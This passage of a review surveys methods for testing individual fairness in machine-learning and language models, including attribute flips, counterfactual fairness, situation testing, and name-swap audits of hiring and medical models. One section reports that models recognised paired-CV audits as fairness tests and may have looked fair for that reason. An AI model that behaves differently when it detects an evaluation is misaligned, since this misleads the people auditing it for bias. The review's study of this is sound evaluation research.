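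BoxQTE measures a property of the model, but it gives every possible input equal weight, so applicants aged 3 count as much as applicants aged 53 in the three-tree example. A bank that wants to know how many of its customers are affected would do better to flip the attribute in a representative sample of applications. Huang and colleagues did something similar with dataset records, and flipping race changed the decision for 0.8% to 2.5% of them in 12 networks trained on Adult. That rate still doesn't show which group loses out. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out that tools of this kind usually report that discriminatory instances exist and don't test whether differences between groups are statistically significant.

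### People who could not exist

Most search tools keep each attribute within the range found in the training data. This excludes an age of 300 but still allows unlikely combinations, such as a 17-year-old widow with a doctorate. Solvers need similar restrictions, or they may return a person with two marital statuses.

Quan and colleagues compared generated inputs with the original data and found that, on average, the inputs from every tool were close to the data. But the average can be close even when many of the inputs describe people who could not exist. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) says that gradient-based tools often fail to produce natural instances.

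Latent Imitator, from 2023, tries to avoid this with a generative adversarial network. One part of the network, the generator, produces records, and another part is trained to tell them from real ones, until they become hard to distinguish. Latent Imitator then searches the records the generator can produce, concentrating on those near its estimate of the model's cut-off. According to Quan and colleagues, training the generator takes time and the estimate is not always accurate.

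On the German Credit dataset, with age as the protected attribute, Latent Imitator found no discriminatory instances in a network where GRFT found 497,263. It may be that hardly any of GRFT's instances described plausible people, or that Latent Imitator's generator or its estimate of the cut-off was poor. The counts don't show which explanation is right, so an auditor would have to examine some of GRFT's instances, ideally with someone who knows what real loan applications look like.

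Starting from real records is simpler. CausalFT accepts a pair only if at least one record comes from the test data. The other may still be unrealistic, for example if it describes a woman as a husband. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) uses attribute flips to find instances, but for some programs it also updates features that depend on the protected attribute.

### Retraining on the instances

Developers can also use the instances to improve a model. ADF and EIDIG take a random 5% of those they find, label them by majority vote, add them to the training data and retrain the model. The vote is necessary because an invented applicant has no real decision or outcome to use as a label.

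Huang and colleagues examined one network before and after retraining. Changing protected attributes altered the decision for 9.33% of sampled records before retraining, 2.61% after retraining with ADF, and 1.00% and 1.24% after retraining with two versions of EIDIG. PyFair still found at least one discriminatory instance in every retrained network.

Quan and colleagues compared retraining with two alternatives. One adds a copy of every training record with the protected attribute flipped and the label unchanged. The other, which they proposed, penalises the model during training for any difference between its outputs for a record and its flipped copies. The table shows how many instances GRFT found in each model, averaged over the protected attributes. LSAC is a dataset about law students.

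| Dataset | Original model | Retrained on instances | Flipped copies added | Penalty on differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 476,989 | 92,804 | 7,284 | 1,145 |
| Bank Marketing | 138,389 | 91,530 | 7,931 | 400 |
| German Credit | 367,765 | 144,650 | 14,773 | 12,471 |
| COMPAS | 372 | 928 | 241 | 31 |
| LSAC | 545,584 | 405,760 | 5,858 | 206 |
| Average accuracy | 80.4% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 79.8% |

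Counts are more informative here because the tool and the possible inputs are the same within each row. Retraining on instances lowered the count on four datasets but raised it on COMPAS. Adding flipped copies worked much better on all five and required no search. Finding hundreds of thousands of instances may therefore be unnecessary if the only aim is to stop a model from reacting to the protected attribute.

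A low count can also come from a bad model. Another method that Quan and colleagues tested produced models that gave everyone the same output on German Credit and COMPAS, so there were no instances for any tool to find. The method's accuracy on COMPAS was 53%.

Du and Chen also retrained models on the pairs that CausalFT found, after giving the invented member of each pair the same label as the real one. In their six-layer neural networks, this cut the share of generated inputs that were instances by up to 29 percentage points and lowered accuracy by up to 5.8 points. The relabelling makes each pair consistent even if the real person's label is wrong. For example, if the bank wrongly refused a woman, her male copy enters the training data as another refusal.

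The simplest way to remove every discriminatory instance is to delete the protected attribute from the model's inputs, but the model can still discriminate through proxies. BoxQTE proved that one tree model trained on Adult had a fairness measure of 1 for sex, meaning that changing a person's sex never changed its prediction. However, Adult also has a relationship column, with values such as "husband" and "wife", and Du and Chen's causal analysis selected it as the feature most closely tied to sex. A model could favour husbands over wives and still pass, because the test changes only the person's sex and leaves "wife" in the relationship column.

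## Changing the protected attribute together with what depends on it

The relationship column in Adult can also cause false flags. *FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted a high income for a black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner and was listed as a "husband". Changing only his sex made the model predict a low income, so the attribute flip flagged him. But the flipped record described a woman who was a husband. Changing "husband" to "wife" as well made the model predict a high income again.

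To estimate how often an attribute flip gives the wrong answer, Yu and colleagues drew 100 test cases for Adult at random and judged by hand what else should change along with sex. The attribute flip flagged 20.4% of the cases where this adjusted comparison showed no discrimination, and missed 27.5% of the cases where it showed discrimination. With 100 cases, these rates match 10 false flags out of 49 and 14 misses out of 51, so about a fifth of the flip's flags and a quarter of its passes were wrong.

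These figures depend on the researchers' judgement, and a survey they ran suggests that other people might judge differently. They asked 17 students to turn a man's record into a similar woman's that the model treated worse, changing up to seven other features. Nine succeeded. In 12 reviews, classmates called every new record realistic, but six of the reviews said the new record was too different from the original. The students also disagreed about whether someone who has separated can still be a husband or wife. A tester who can change so many features can find a difference in treatment by changing one that matters to income, such as education.

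Some attributes affect too many columns for a tester to correct by hand. Li, Xia and Liu (2023), in *Learning Antidote Data to Individual Unfairness*, point out that changing only age can produce a ten-year-old with a doctorate. They train a generator on pairs of similar real people so that it produces more plausible counterparts. A tester can also write down how the protected attribute affects each feature and calculate the changes.

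### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, do this with a causal model, a set of equations that describes how each feature depends on others and on unrecorded background factors. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every alternative value a′ of the protected attribute,

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

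Here A is the protected attribute, X is the person's other features, U is the background factors and Ŷ is the prediction. The arrow means setting A to the value shown and using the equations to recalculate everything that depends on it. Both sides describe the same person, whose recorded values are x and a. The equation must hold for every possible prediction y.

The loan simulation in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* shows how to calculate a counterfactual. Its equations are:

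- salary = background salary − a penalty for women
- balance = 0.3 × salary + background balance − a second penalty for women

The penalties average $15,000 and $1,200. One woman has a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,948. Her published counterfactual implies estimated penalties of $15,796 and about $1,165. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer the background factors from her record. Her background salary is 35,000 + 15,796 = $50,796. Her background balance is 7,948 − 0.3 × 35,000 + 1,165 = −$1,387.
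2. **Action:** set her sex to male, which removes both penalties.
3. **Prediction:** recalculate the other features. Her salary becomes $50,796 and her balance 0.3 × 50,796 − 1,387 = $13,852.

Her salary plus five times her balance is $74,740, and her counterfactual's total is $120,056. Both are below the $225,000 cut-off, so the bank would refuse both. She has lost a lot of money because of her sex, but this test doesn't flag her.

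Counterfactual fairness and the attribute flip can give opposite results. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's preference for red equals their aggression score, plus 1 if they belong to that group. A member with an aggression score of 3 then has a preference of 4. The table compares two formulas for this driver's risk.

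| Formula | Actual driver | Only race changed | Counterfactual driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for red | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Preference for red, minus 1 for group members | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The first formula does not use race, so it passes the attribute-flip test, but it overcharges the group and fails counterfactual fairness. The second uses race to correct for the group's taste in cars. This makes it fail the attribute-flip test, but it satisfies counterfactual fairness and measures aggression exactly. A ban on using race as an input would rule out the second formula, which is fairer and more accurate.

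The simplest way to build a counterfactually fair model is to use only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect, but the data may not contain any. Kusner and colleagues tested another method on records of 21,790 law students. They estimated how race and sex affected students' earlier grades and entrance exam scores, subtracted those effects, and used what remained to predict first-year grades. The typical prediction error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the features. Removing only race and sex gave an error of 0.894, but the predictions still depended on race through the grades and scores.

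A model that predicts every loan default correctly can also fail the test. This happens if prejudiced employers make some borrowers more likely to lose their jobs and default, since race is then a cause of default. Kusner and colleagues accept this, because they don't want lenders to penalise people for the effects of other people's discrimination.

### Matching groups without a causal model

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) uses optimal transport instead of a causal model. In the simplest case, with equal numbers of women and men, this method pairs each woman with a different man so that the total difference within pairs is as small as possible.

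Suppose three women earn $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, and three men earn $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. A nearest-neighbour search would compare the woman on $40,000 with the man on the same salary. FlipTest minimises the sum of the squared differences, which penalises one large gap more than several small ones, so it pairs each woman with a man who earns $10,000 more. A lender that requires $45,000 would refuse the woman on $40,000 but approve her counterpart on $50,000, so FlipTest would flag her.

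The method also finds women who did better than their male counterparts. If as many women did better as did worse, men and women have equal approval rates, but particular subgroups may still be disadvantaged. Black and colleagues tested a hiring model that used hair length and work experience but not gender. The women who did better than their male counterparts had much longer hair than the women who did worse.

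FlipTest treats any difference between the groups as something to remove, whatever its cause. In the hiring example, the women who did worse had much less experience than their counterparts, and an employer might legitimately consider experience. Black and colleagues therefore warn that a flagged person is not necessarily a victim of discrimination, and they recommend asking an expert whether the features behind the difference are justified.

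### Counterfactual situation testing

Like ordinary situation testing, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* finds the k women nearest to a woman's actual record, but it looks for the k men nearest to her counterfactual record instead of her actual one. It does this because a woman may have had to work harder than a man to reach the same salary, and comparing her with men on that salary would ignore the extra effort. In the experiments, the method flagged a woman if the refusal rate among the k women was higher than among the k men by any amount.

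With k set at 15, the new method flagged all 55 women whom ordinary situation testing flagged, and it also flagged 233 others. The table gives averages for the neighbours of those 233.

| Comparators | Refused, out of 15 | Salary | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women near her record | 13.7 | $86,332 | $24,734 |
| Men near her record | 14.8 | $85,911 | $24,790 |
| Men near her counterfactual | 0.8 | $96,898 | $28,677 |

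The bank refused nearly all the women and men near her actual record, so ordinary situation testing found no sign of discrimination. It approved nearly all the men near her counterfactual record, who had about $10,000 more in salary and $4,000 more in the bank.

### Four tests of the same bank

The bank approved about 39% of women and 61% of men. The next table shows how many of the 1,712 women each test flags. The zeros for the attribute flip follow from the bank's rule, and the other figures are experimental results.

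| Test | k = 15 | k = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute flip | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary situation testing | 55 | 204 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 | 534 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 | 376 |

The attribute flip flags nobody because the bank's rule uses only salary and balance. Changing only an applicant's sex leaves both amounts the same, so the decision stays the same too. This holds for every possible applicant, so no search could find an individual discriminatory instance.

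Each of the 55 women flagged by ordinary situation testing must have had at least one comparator whose salary or balance differed from her own. If all 15 women and all 15 men had exactly her salary and balance, the bank would make the same decision for all of them, and the two groups' refusal rates would be equal. The 55 flags therefore depend on imperfect matches, if "similar" means having the same salary and balance.

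Exact matches are almost impossible in this dataset. Every man's salary is a multiple of $10,000, and the women's penalties are multiples of $1,500. A woman can share a salary with a man only if her penalty is also a multiple of $10,000, which is true of about one woman in 500.

The researchers also ran the test in reverse, looking for women the bank had favoured. Ordinary situation testing found 45, although nothing in the simulation favoured women. This supports the same explanation, because poor matches can produce errors in both directions. The two counterfactual methods found no favoured women.

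All 55 women are also among the 288, so the penalties may well have harmed the women whom ordinary situation testing flagged. But the mismatches that led it to flag them are not evidence of that harm.

A counterfactual fairness test flags a woman when the bank refused her but would approve her counterfactual. The causal model raises every woman's salary and balance by about the same amounts, adding about $45,300 to her total. The test therefore flags refused women with totals between about $179,700 and $225,000. Like an attribute flip, it misses people far from the cut-off, even if they lost as much.

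With 15 neighbours, counterfactual situation testing flags fewer women than counterfactual fairness does, because it also checks how the bank treated real men near each counterfactual. In one case, the bank would have approved a woman's counterfactual, but it refused all 15 men nearest to the counterfactual and all 15 women nearest to her. Counterfactual fairness flagged her, but counterfactual situation testing did not, because the two groups had the same refusal rate.

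A second version of the method includes the woman and her counterfactual in their groups. It flags everyone that counterfactual fairness flags and 44 others, 420 women in total. The paper presents these 44 as discrimination that counterfactual fairness misses, but the bank must have given all of them the loan. Each got the same decision as her counterfactual, and the published averages show no refusals in their male comparison groups, which include the counterfactuals. The method flagged them because the bank refused some women near them, so they were close to the cut-off.

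### Law school applicants

The researchers repeated the comparison on the law student records that Kusner and colleagues used. The grades and exam scores are real, but the admission decisions are not. The researchers invented a rule based on the typical requirements of a top law school:

0.6 × undergraduate grade average + 0.4 × entrance exam score > 20.8

The exam score can add up to 19.2 points and grades only 2.4, even though grades have the larger weight in the formula, because the exam score runs to 48 and grades only to 4. The rule admits 505 of the 21,790 applicants. The table shows how many each method flagged with k set at 15.

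| Method | By race | By sex | By both, tested separately | As non-white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 33 | 77 | 5 | 14 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 256 | 78 | 8 | 130 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 231 | 56 | 5 | 113 |

Using counterfactuals produced almost eight times as many flags for race but only one more for sex. Kusner and colleagues had found only a weak link between sex and these grades and scores. A woman's counterfactual is therefore similar to her own record, so both kinds of situation testing compare her with similar groups of men.

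The last two columns compare multiple and intersectional discrimination. For multiple discrimination, the method must flag a non-white woman in both the comparison by race and the comparison by sex. For intersectional discrimination, it treats "non-white woman" as a single category and compares her with everyone outside it. According to *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, EU law recognises only multiple discrimination. The method found eight cases of multiple discrimination and 130 of intersectional discrimination, and the 130 include all eight.

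Among the other 122 women, average refusal rates were as follows.

| Comparison | Her group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| By race | 93% | 23% |
| By sex | 96% | 94% |
| As a non-white woman | 93% | 1% |

These women fail the test for multiple discrimination mainly because the comparison by sex shows almost no difference. The comparison by race shows a very large difference, so many of them could probably have claimed discrimination by race alone. Lawyers often advise complainants to concentrate on the stronger attribute for this reason. The experiment shows that requiring two separate findings can exclude people with a strong case. It is weaker evidence of a harm that affects only non-white women, since race accounts for most of the difference.

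### Whether sex and race can be varied

All these methods test how a decision would differ if someone's sex or race were different. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is the wrong way to detect discrimination. On this view, calling an action discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so measuring the effect of race can't settle whether an action is discriminatory. Settling that requires an account of what makes race a social category and a moral theory of how people should be treated given what race is.

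*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the argument to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. Causal analysts commonly treat sex and choice of department as separate causes of admission. They isolate the direct effect of sex by holding the department fixed, which assumes that they can change one link in the causal model without changing the others.

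Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption. They compare it to measuring the effect of being Catholic separately from Mass, the pope's authority and belief in the resurrection. An individual Catholic can stop going to Mass, but Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not an effect of being Catholic. Similarly, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. Sex would mean something different in a world where men and women were equally likely to apply to mathematics departments, so we can't necessarily use admission rates from that world to judge whether Berkeley discriminated.

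They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and may be wrong, but it isn't like sex discrimination, because attached earlobes have no social significance. If society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become a more serious kind of wrong. The social patterns that a causal model treats as effects of sex are therefore part of why sex discrimination matters.

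*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reviews work in philosophy and social science and similarly argues that counterfactual changes to many social categories may not make sense.

Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" can be shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible on its own even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, researchers can change the name on a job application to change the race an employer perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) extend their objection to this approach, which treats the effect of race as the effect of perceived race.

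In another reply, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* says its critics overlook that a causal model also changes the person's other features. This answers the complaint that it is unfair to compare a woman with men on the same salary. But the method still treats sex as a switch that adds or removes fixed penalties while everything else in society works as before. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) similarly criticises methods that count only some routes from race to an outcome as unfair, because they still switch race on and off in a diagram. The loan simulation can't settle this dispute because the researchers built sex into it as that kind of switch.

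The objection is weaker against the narrow claim that a model reacts to the sex field in its input, because a tester can change that field alone and see whether the output changes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can easily imagine a similar test of human decisions, in which someone tells a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects the pope's infallibility and then observes the decision. But they dispute whether the result measures the effect of Catholicism itself.

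Their alternative is a diagram of the practices and beliefs that make up a social category, which people could use to debate what is fair. The diagram might help a court decide whether a bank should rely on salaries that reflect past discrimination. But it doesn't provide a way to pick out individual applicants from thousands of loan records.

### A causal model without a ground truth

Even people who accept counterfactuals about sex may disagree about the equations. Kusner and colleagues say these equations generally can't be proved wrong, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

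Suppose half of men earn $50,000 and half earn $100,000, while half of women earn $40,000 and half earn $80,000. Two causal models fit these figures equally well.

| Woman's salary | Salary as a man, model 1 | Salary as a man, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| $80,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

If a lender requires a salary of $90,000, it refuses both women. Counterfactual fairness flags the woman on $80,000 under model 1 and the woman on $40,000 under model 2. Even if we could assign people's sex at random, both models would predict the same salaries. Model 1 seems far more plausible, but we can't tell from the salary data that it is right.

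Knowing the correct equations may not be enough either. The loan simulation drew each woman's salary penalty at random, so one woman might have lost $6,000 and another $24,000. The causal model can't separate the penalty from the rest of a woman's salary, so it adds roughly the average penalty to both women's salaries. This can produce the wrong result for an individual even when the average is right.

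*Counterfactual Situation Testing* accepts that the causal model has no ground truth, and requires experts and the people affected to agree on a model before testing begins. In a lawsuit, however, the two sides have opposite interests. If the bank's expert persuaded everyone that sex had no effect on salary or balance, every woman's counterfactual would have the same finances as she does. Counterfactual fairness would then flag no women instead of 376, and counterfactual situation testing would become ordinary situation testing and flag 55 instead of 288. The complainants would need outside evidence, such as studies of pay, to justify including these effects in the model.

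The researchers also admit that testing for indirect discrimination in a society known to be unequal can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy". They reply that the bank can defend its use of salary as a business need. A woman whose salary reflects past discrimination may be less able to repay a large loan than her counterfactual, and lending her too much could bankrupt her. In their view, the test is still useful because it shows that salary isn't a neutral measure, even if the bank is entitled to use it.

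When experts can't agree on one causal model, Kusner and colleagues suggest training the predictor to be approximately fair under several. An auditor could test each woman under every model the parties consider plausible. A flag that appears under all of them would be stronger evidence than one that depends on a single disputed equation.

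## Testing text inputs and language models

To test a model on text such as a CV, a loan request or a question to a chatbot, a tester has to change the words that reveal someone's identity, such as a name, a pronoun or the phrase "a Black woman", then give both versions to the model and compare the outputs. In a table, the tester only has to change the one cell that holds the protected attribute.

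The test goes back to Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, who called it counterfactual token fairness. They studied a model that scores online comments for toxicity. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their definition takes a list of identity words, swaps one for another wherever it occurs in a comment, and requires that

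|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

f(x) is the model's score for comment x, x′ is any swapped version, and ε is the largest difference in scores the tester will accept. The scores for the two sentences above differ by 0.96. Because the definition compares scores, it can detect a difference that doesn't change the final label, which the search for individual discriminatory instances would miss.

The average gap for short non-toxic comments was 0.14. Replacing every identity word with the same placeholder removed the gap, but the model then wrongly gave both sentences a 61% chance of being toxic. Penalising the gap during training worked better, giving both a 14% chance. For identity words left out of training, the penalty reduced the average gap only slightly, from 0.091 to 0.076.

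Sentences that differ only in an identity word shouldn't always get equal scores. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. The model with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the original model had caught, and Garg and colleagues judged that the identity word affected the meaning in 27 of them.

### Making the pairs

Word substitution needs a list of words to swap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, extended the gradient-based tool ADF to text and had to compile the lists by hand. Their "country" attribute alone had 160 values. Some words on such lists have several meanings, so swapping them can change something other than a person's identity. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and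 Regard Classification*, give the examples "blind date" and "Asian cuisine".

Changing one word can also leave related words that no longer fit. If a tester replaces "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians go to church", the new sentence is odd for reasons unrelated to bias, like a record that lists a woman as a "husband". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) deals with longer texts by changing several identity words together.

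Templates avoid many of these errors because the tester writes the text around a slot for the identity. But the words in the slot can carry other information. For example, a name may suggest social class as well as race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested the model gemma3 12B, which rated patients' pain from 0 to 10, with two names for white men. Ratings for the other patients were on average 0.133 points higher than for Greg Baker but only 0.010 higher than for Todd Walsh. A tester who used only Greg Baker would have attributed the difference to race and sex, though it came mostly from the name.

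A language model can also rewrite the whole text, which handles grammar better but may change more than the tester intended. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) used Llama 3.1 405B to swap "he" and "she" in 2,000 medical questions. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) used a medical language model to write 815 variants of 20 questions, then used further prompts to filter out pairs with implausible identities or too many differences, and kept 200 pairs. In *DeVisE* (2025), which altered hospital notes, human checks found no errors in demographic details taken from structured records, but about 5% of the vital signs extracted by a language model were wrong.

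Swapping a person's identity in a text is a bad test of fairness if identity ought to affect the answer, even if the rewrite is perfect. *FairMedQA* (2025) started with 1,273 medical exam questions and kept 801 after removing those unsuited to identity swaps, such as questions about gynaecological conditions.

### Identical CVs with different names

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of job candidates. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. The names came from earlier experiments on human employers, and the paper reports no new check of the names by human readers. The table shows five of the models.

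| Model and release year | Pairs with different answers | Yes to white candidate only | Yes to Black candidate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | 5.8% | 953 | 443 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 15.2% | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-oss-120b, 2025 | 11.7% | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| Gemma-4-31B, 2026 | 2.3% | 193 | 354 |
| GLM-5.1, 2026 | 5.9% | 511 | 895 |

The share of pairs in which the two inputs got different answers was almost the same for GPT-3.5-turbo and GLM-5.1, but GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names and GLM-5.1 favoured Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white names. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear preference.

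An attribute flip would flag all 2,803 of GPT-oss-120b's mismatched pairs, but these split almost evenly between favouring the white candidate and favouring the Black candidate. The model may favour white candidates for some jobs and Black candidates for others, so that the differences cancel out, as they did for the bank with purple and green applicants. Or any change of name may alter its output. Comparing two white names on the same CV would help to separate these explanations, but Gao and colleagues did not do this.

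They also tested race and gender together by comparing men with women of the same race. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap: it output yes for only the woman in 3,926 of 48,048 pairs and for only the man in 1,137. The published figures combine both races, so they don't show whether Black women fared differently from white women.

### Random output

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of outputting "yes" for each of two versions of a CV that differ only in the applicant's name. If a tester draws one answer for each version, the answers will differ 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). The tester would then flag the CV even though the name didn't change the probability of a "yes".

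In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's decisions change when the prompt stays the same. They ran 16 invented medical cases through a model ten times each and recorded six yes/no decisions per case. Two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, perhaps partly because the prompt gave no criteria for that decision. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

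In an earlier audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. Without a baseline from repeated runs of the unchanged prompts, we can't tell how many of those changes were due to gender.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't solve the problem. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes/no decision,

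expected share of differing pairs = average of the two baselines + (difference in the chance of yes)²

The baseline for each version is how often two answers to that same version disagree. The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

| Chance of yes: white name | Chance of yes: Black name | Baseline: white name | Baseline: Black name | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
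| 80% | 70% | 32% | 42% | 38% |
| 80% | 90% | 32% | 18% | 26% |

When the Black candidate's chance is 70%, the average baseline is 37%, so a real disadvantage of ten percentage points adds only one point to the share of differing pairs. When the Black candidate's chance is 90%, the name still changes the chance by ten points, but the pairs differ less often than two answers to the white candidate's CV do. A result below that baseline is therefore not evidence of fairness.

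Counting which candidate each difference favours works better. If the white candidate has an 80% chance of a yes and the Black candidate has a 70% chance, only the white candidate gets a yes in 24% of pairs, and only the Black candidate does in 14%. The difference between these figures is ten points, the same as the gap between the two candidates' chances. One answer per version is enough to find such a tendency across many CVs, and Gao and colleagues used a test of this kind.

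Flagging a single CV requires many answers from the model to both versions of it. A difference of 80 yeses to 70 could easily be chance with 100 answers per version, but the same difference in rates with 400 answers per version, 320 yeses to 280, almost certainly isn't.

Testers can also reduce randomness by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it pick the most likely word each time. This removed all disagreement between repeated runs in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and most of it in the fourth. A model they accessed through an online service still gave inconsistent answers on 2.3% of decisions. Gao and colleagues used a temperature of zero but didn't repeat unchanged prompts, so some of their mismatched pairs may still be due to noise.

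Testing at temperature zero can also misrepresent a system that normally runs with randomness. At temperature zero, the answer changes only if changing the name moves the chance of a yes across 50%, so the test can miss even a large change that stays on one side of 50%.

### Pain treatment by race and sex

Young and Matthews included the unchanged-prompt baseline in their audit of pain treatment. They combined four races with two sexes and compared each of the other seven identities with a white man who had the same symptoms. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or signalled them through a name. In a first study, they tested four models on six cases that no clinician had reviewed. The table shows how often the decision to recommend a strong opioid changed when the prompt stated the patient's identity. Both columns compare answers from separate random draws.

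| Model | Same prompt again | Different identity |
|---|---|---|
| gemma3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| ministral-3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| llama3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% |

Nearly all the changes in the last column would probably have occurred even if the patient had stayed the same. A tester who flagged every changed answer from gemma3 would have flagged about a fifth of the pairs, almost all of them wrongly.

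The second study tested 17 models, some with several settings, and added 50 cases written by a clinical expert. Two physicians had reviewed a random selection of these cases. Most models answered 150 pairs on them for each identity and each way of signalling it. Changing the identity typically altered answers only half a percentage point more often than repeating the prompt did. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests in the whole study. Six were significant under a looser correction, and in all six the model rated Black patients' pain higher or offered them opioids more often.

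These results are stronger for pain ratings than for drugs. On the expert's cases, the data rule out differences of more than about a quarter of a point in the ratings, but how often a model offered an opioid could still differ by up to about 16 percentage points. A hospital's choice of model would matter far more, since the share of answers that gave the white man the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

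### Tests that models can recognise

A model may respond differently to a pair of identical CVs with different names than to an ordinary application, because the pair looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, examined this with 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage. When they asked the models to rank four copies of one application under names that suggested different races, the models always ranked them equally.

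The models also tied every set of copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time for both kinds of set. Their apparently perfect fairness may therefore show only that they detected that the copies were otherwise identical.

Vohra and Ravikiran also disguised the test by having the models rank applications of different quality, with names balanced across them. The models then described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests. Neither the disguised rankings nor separate ratings and yes/no decisions showed significant racial differences. For hiring, the data ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places. Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 places.

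Because the applications in each ranking differ in quality as well as race, researchers can estimate the effect of race only across many rankings. A single ranking cannot show that a particular applicant was placed lower because of race.

### Flagging documents in training data

Researchers have flagged individual sentences and documents in language models' training text, but for reasons other than unequal treatment. Udagawa and colleagues classified sentences from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, by whether they described a group positively, neutrally or negatively. More than 20% of the sentences about white people were negative, the highest share for any racial group. One reported that three white men had made racist comments while assaulting someone. The report may be accurate, and a negative description doesn't show that the writer treated white people worse than others.

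In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) flag sentences that contain stereotypes. They also measure how often each group appears across a dataset, which can't be attributed to any one document. Training models further on the cleaned text did not consistently improve their results on bias tests.

Other work looks for documents that cause bad outputs. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses influence to find training examples that make a model more toxic. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models to check whether influential texts contain the fault themselves. They found that influential examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property under study.

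A language model's bias may also not come from any single training document. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied 1,590 questions to which a model kept giving the same answer, such as "Monarch" when asked for a random butterfly. They could trace only a small fraction of these repeated answers to a specific training example. Prejudices that a model picks up from many texts could be just as hard to trace, although the answers in this study weren't about race or sex.

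No published method appears to flag training documents for treating someone worse than similar documents treat similar people. A loan record describes one applicant and one decision, so a computer can look for similar applicants. A web page may describe several people or none, and often records no decision about anyone. Suppose a newspaper mentions a burglary suspect's ethnicity. To decide whether that was unfair, someone would need to know whether the paper does the same for suspects of other ethnicities, and which burglaries it chose not to report. Swapping the groups named in a document doesn't solve the problem either. In a history of racial segregation, for example, it would make the text false.

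Comparisons are easier when each text has a label. Garg and colleagues trained their models on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. A method like AIM could look for comments that differ mainly in the group they mention but have different labels. But it might not find what causes the error on "Some people are gay". Garg and colleagues cite earlier work that traced such errors to how often words like "gay" appear in toxic comments. This pattern can mislead a model even if every label is correct.

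## Tracing a model's unequal predictions back to training records

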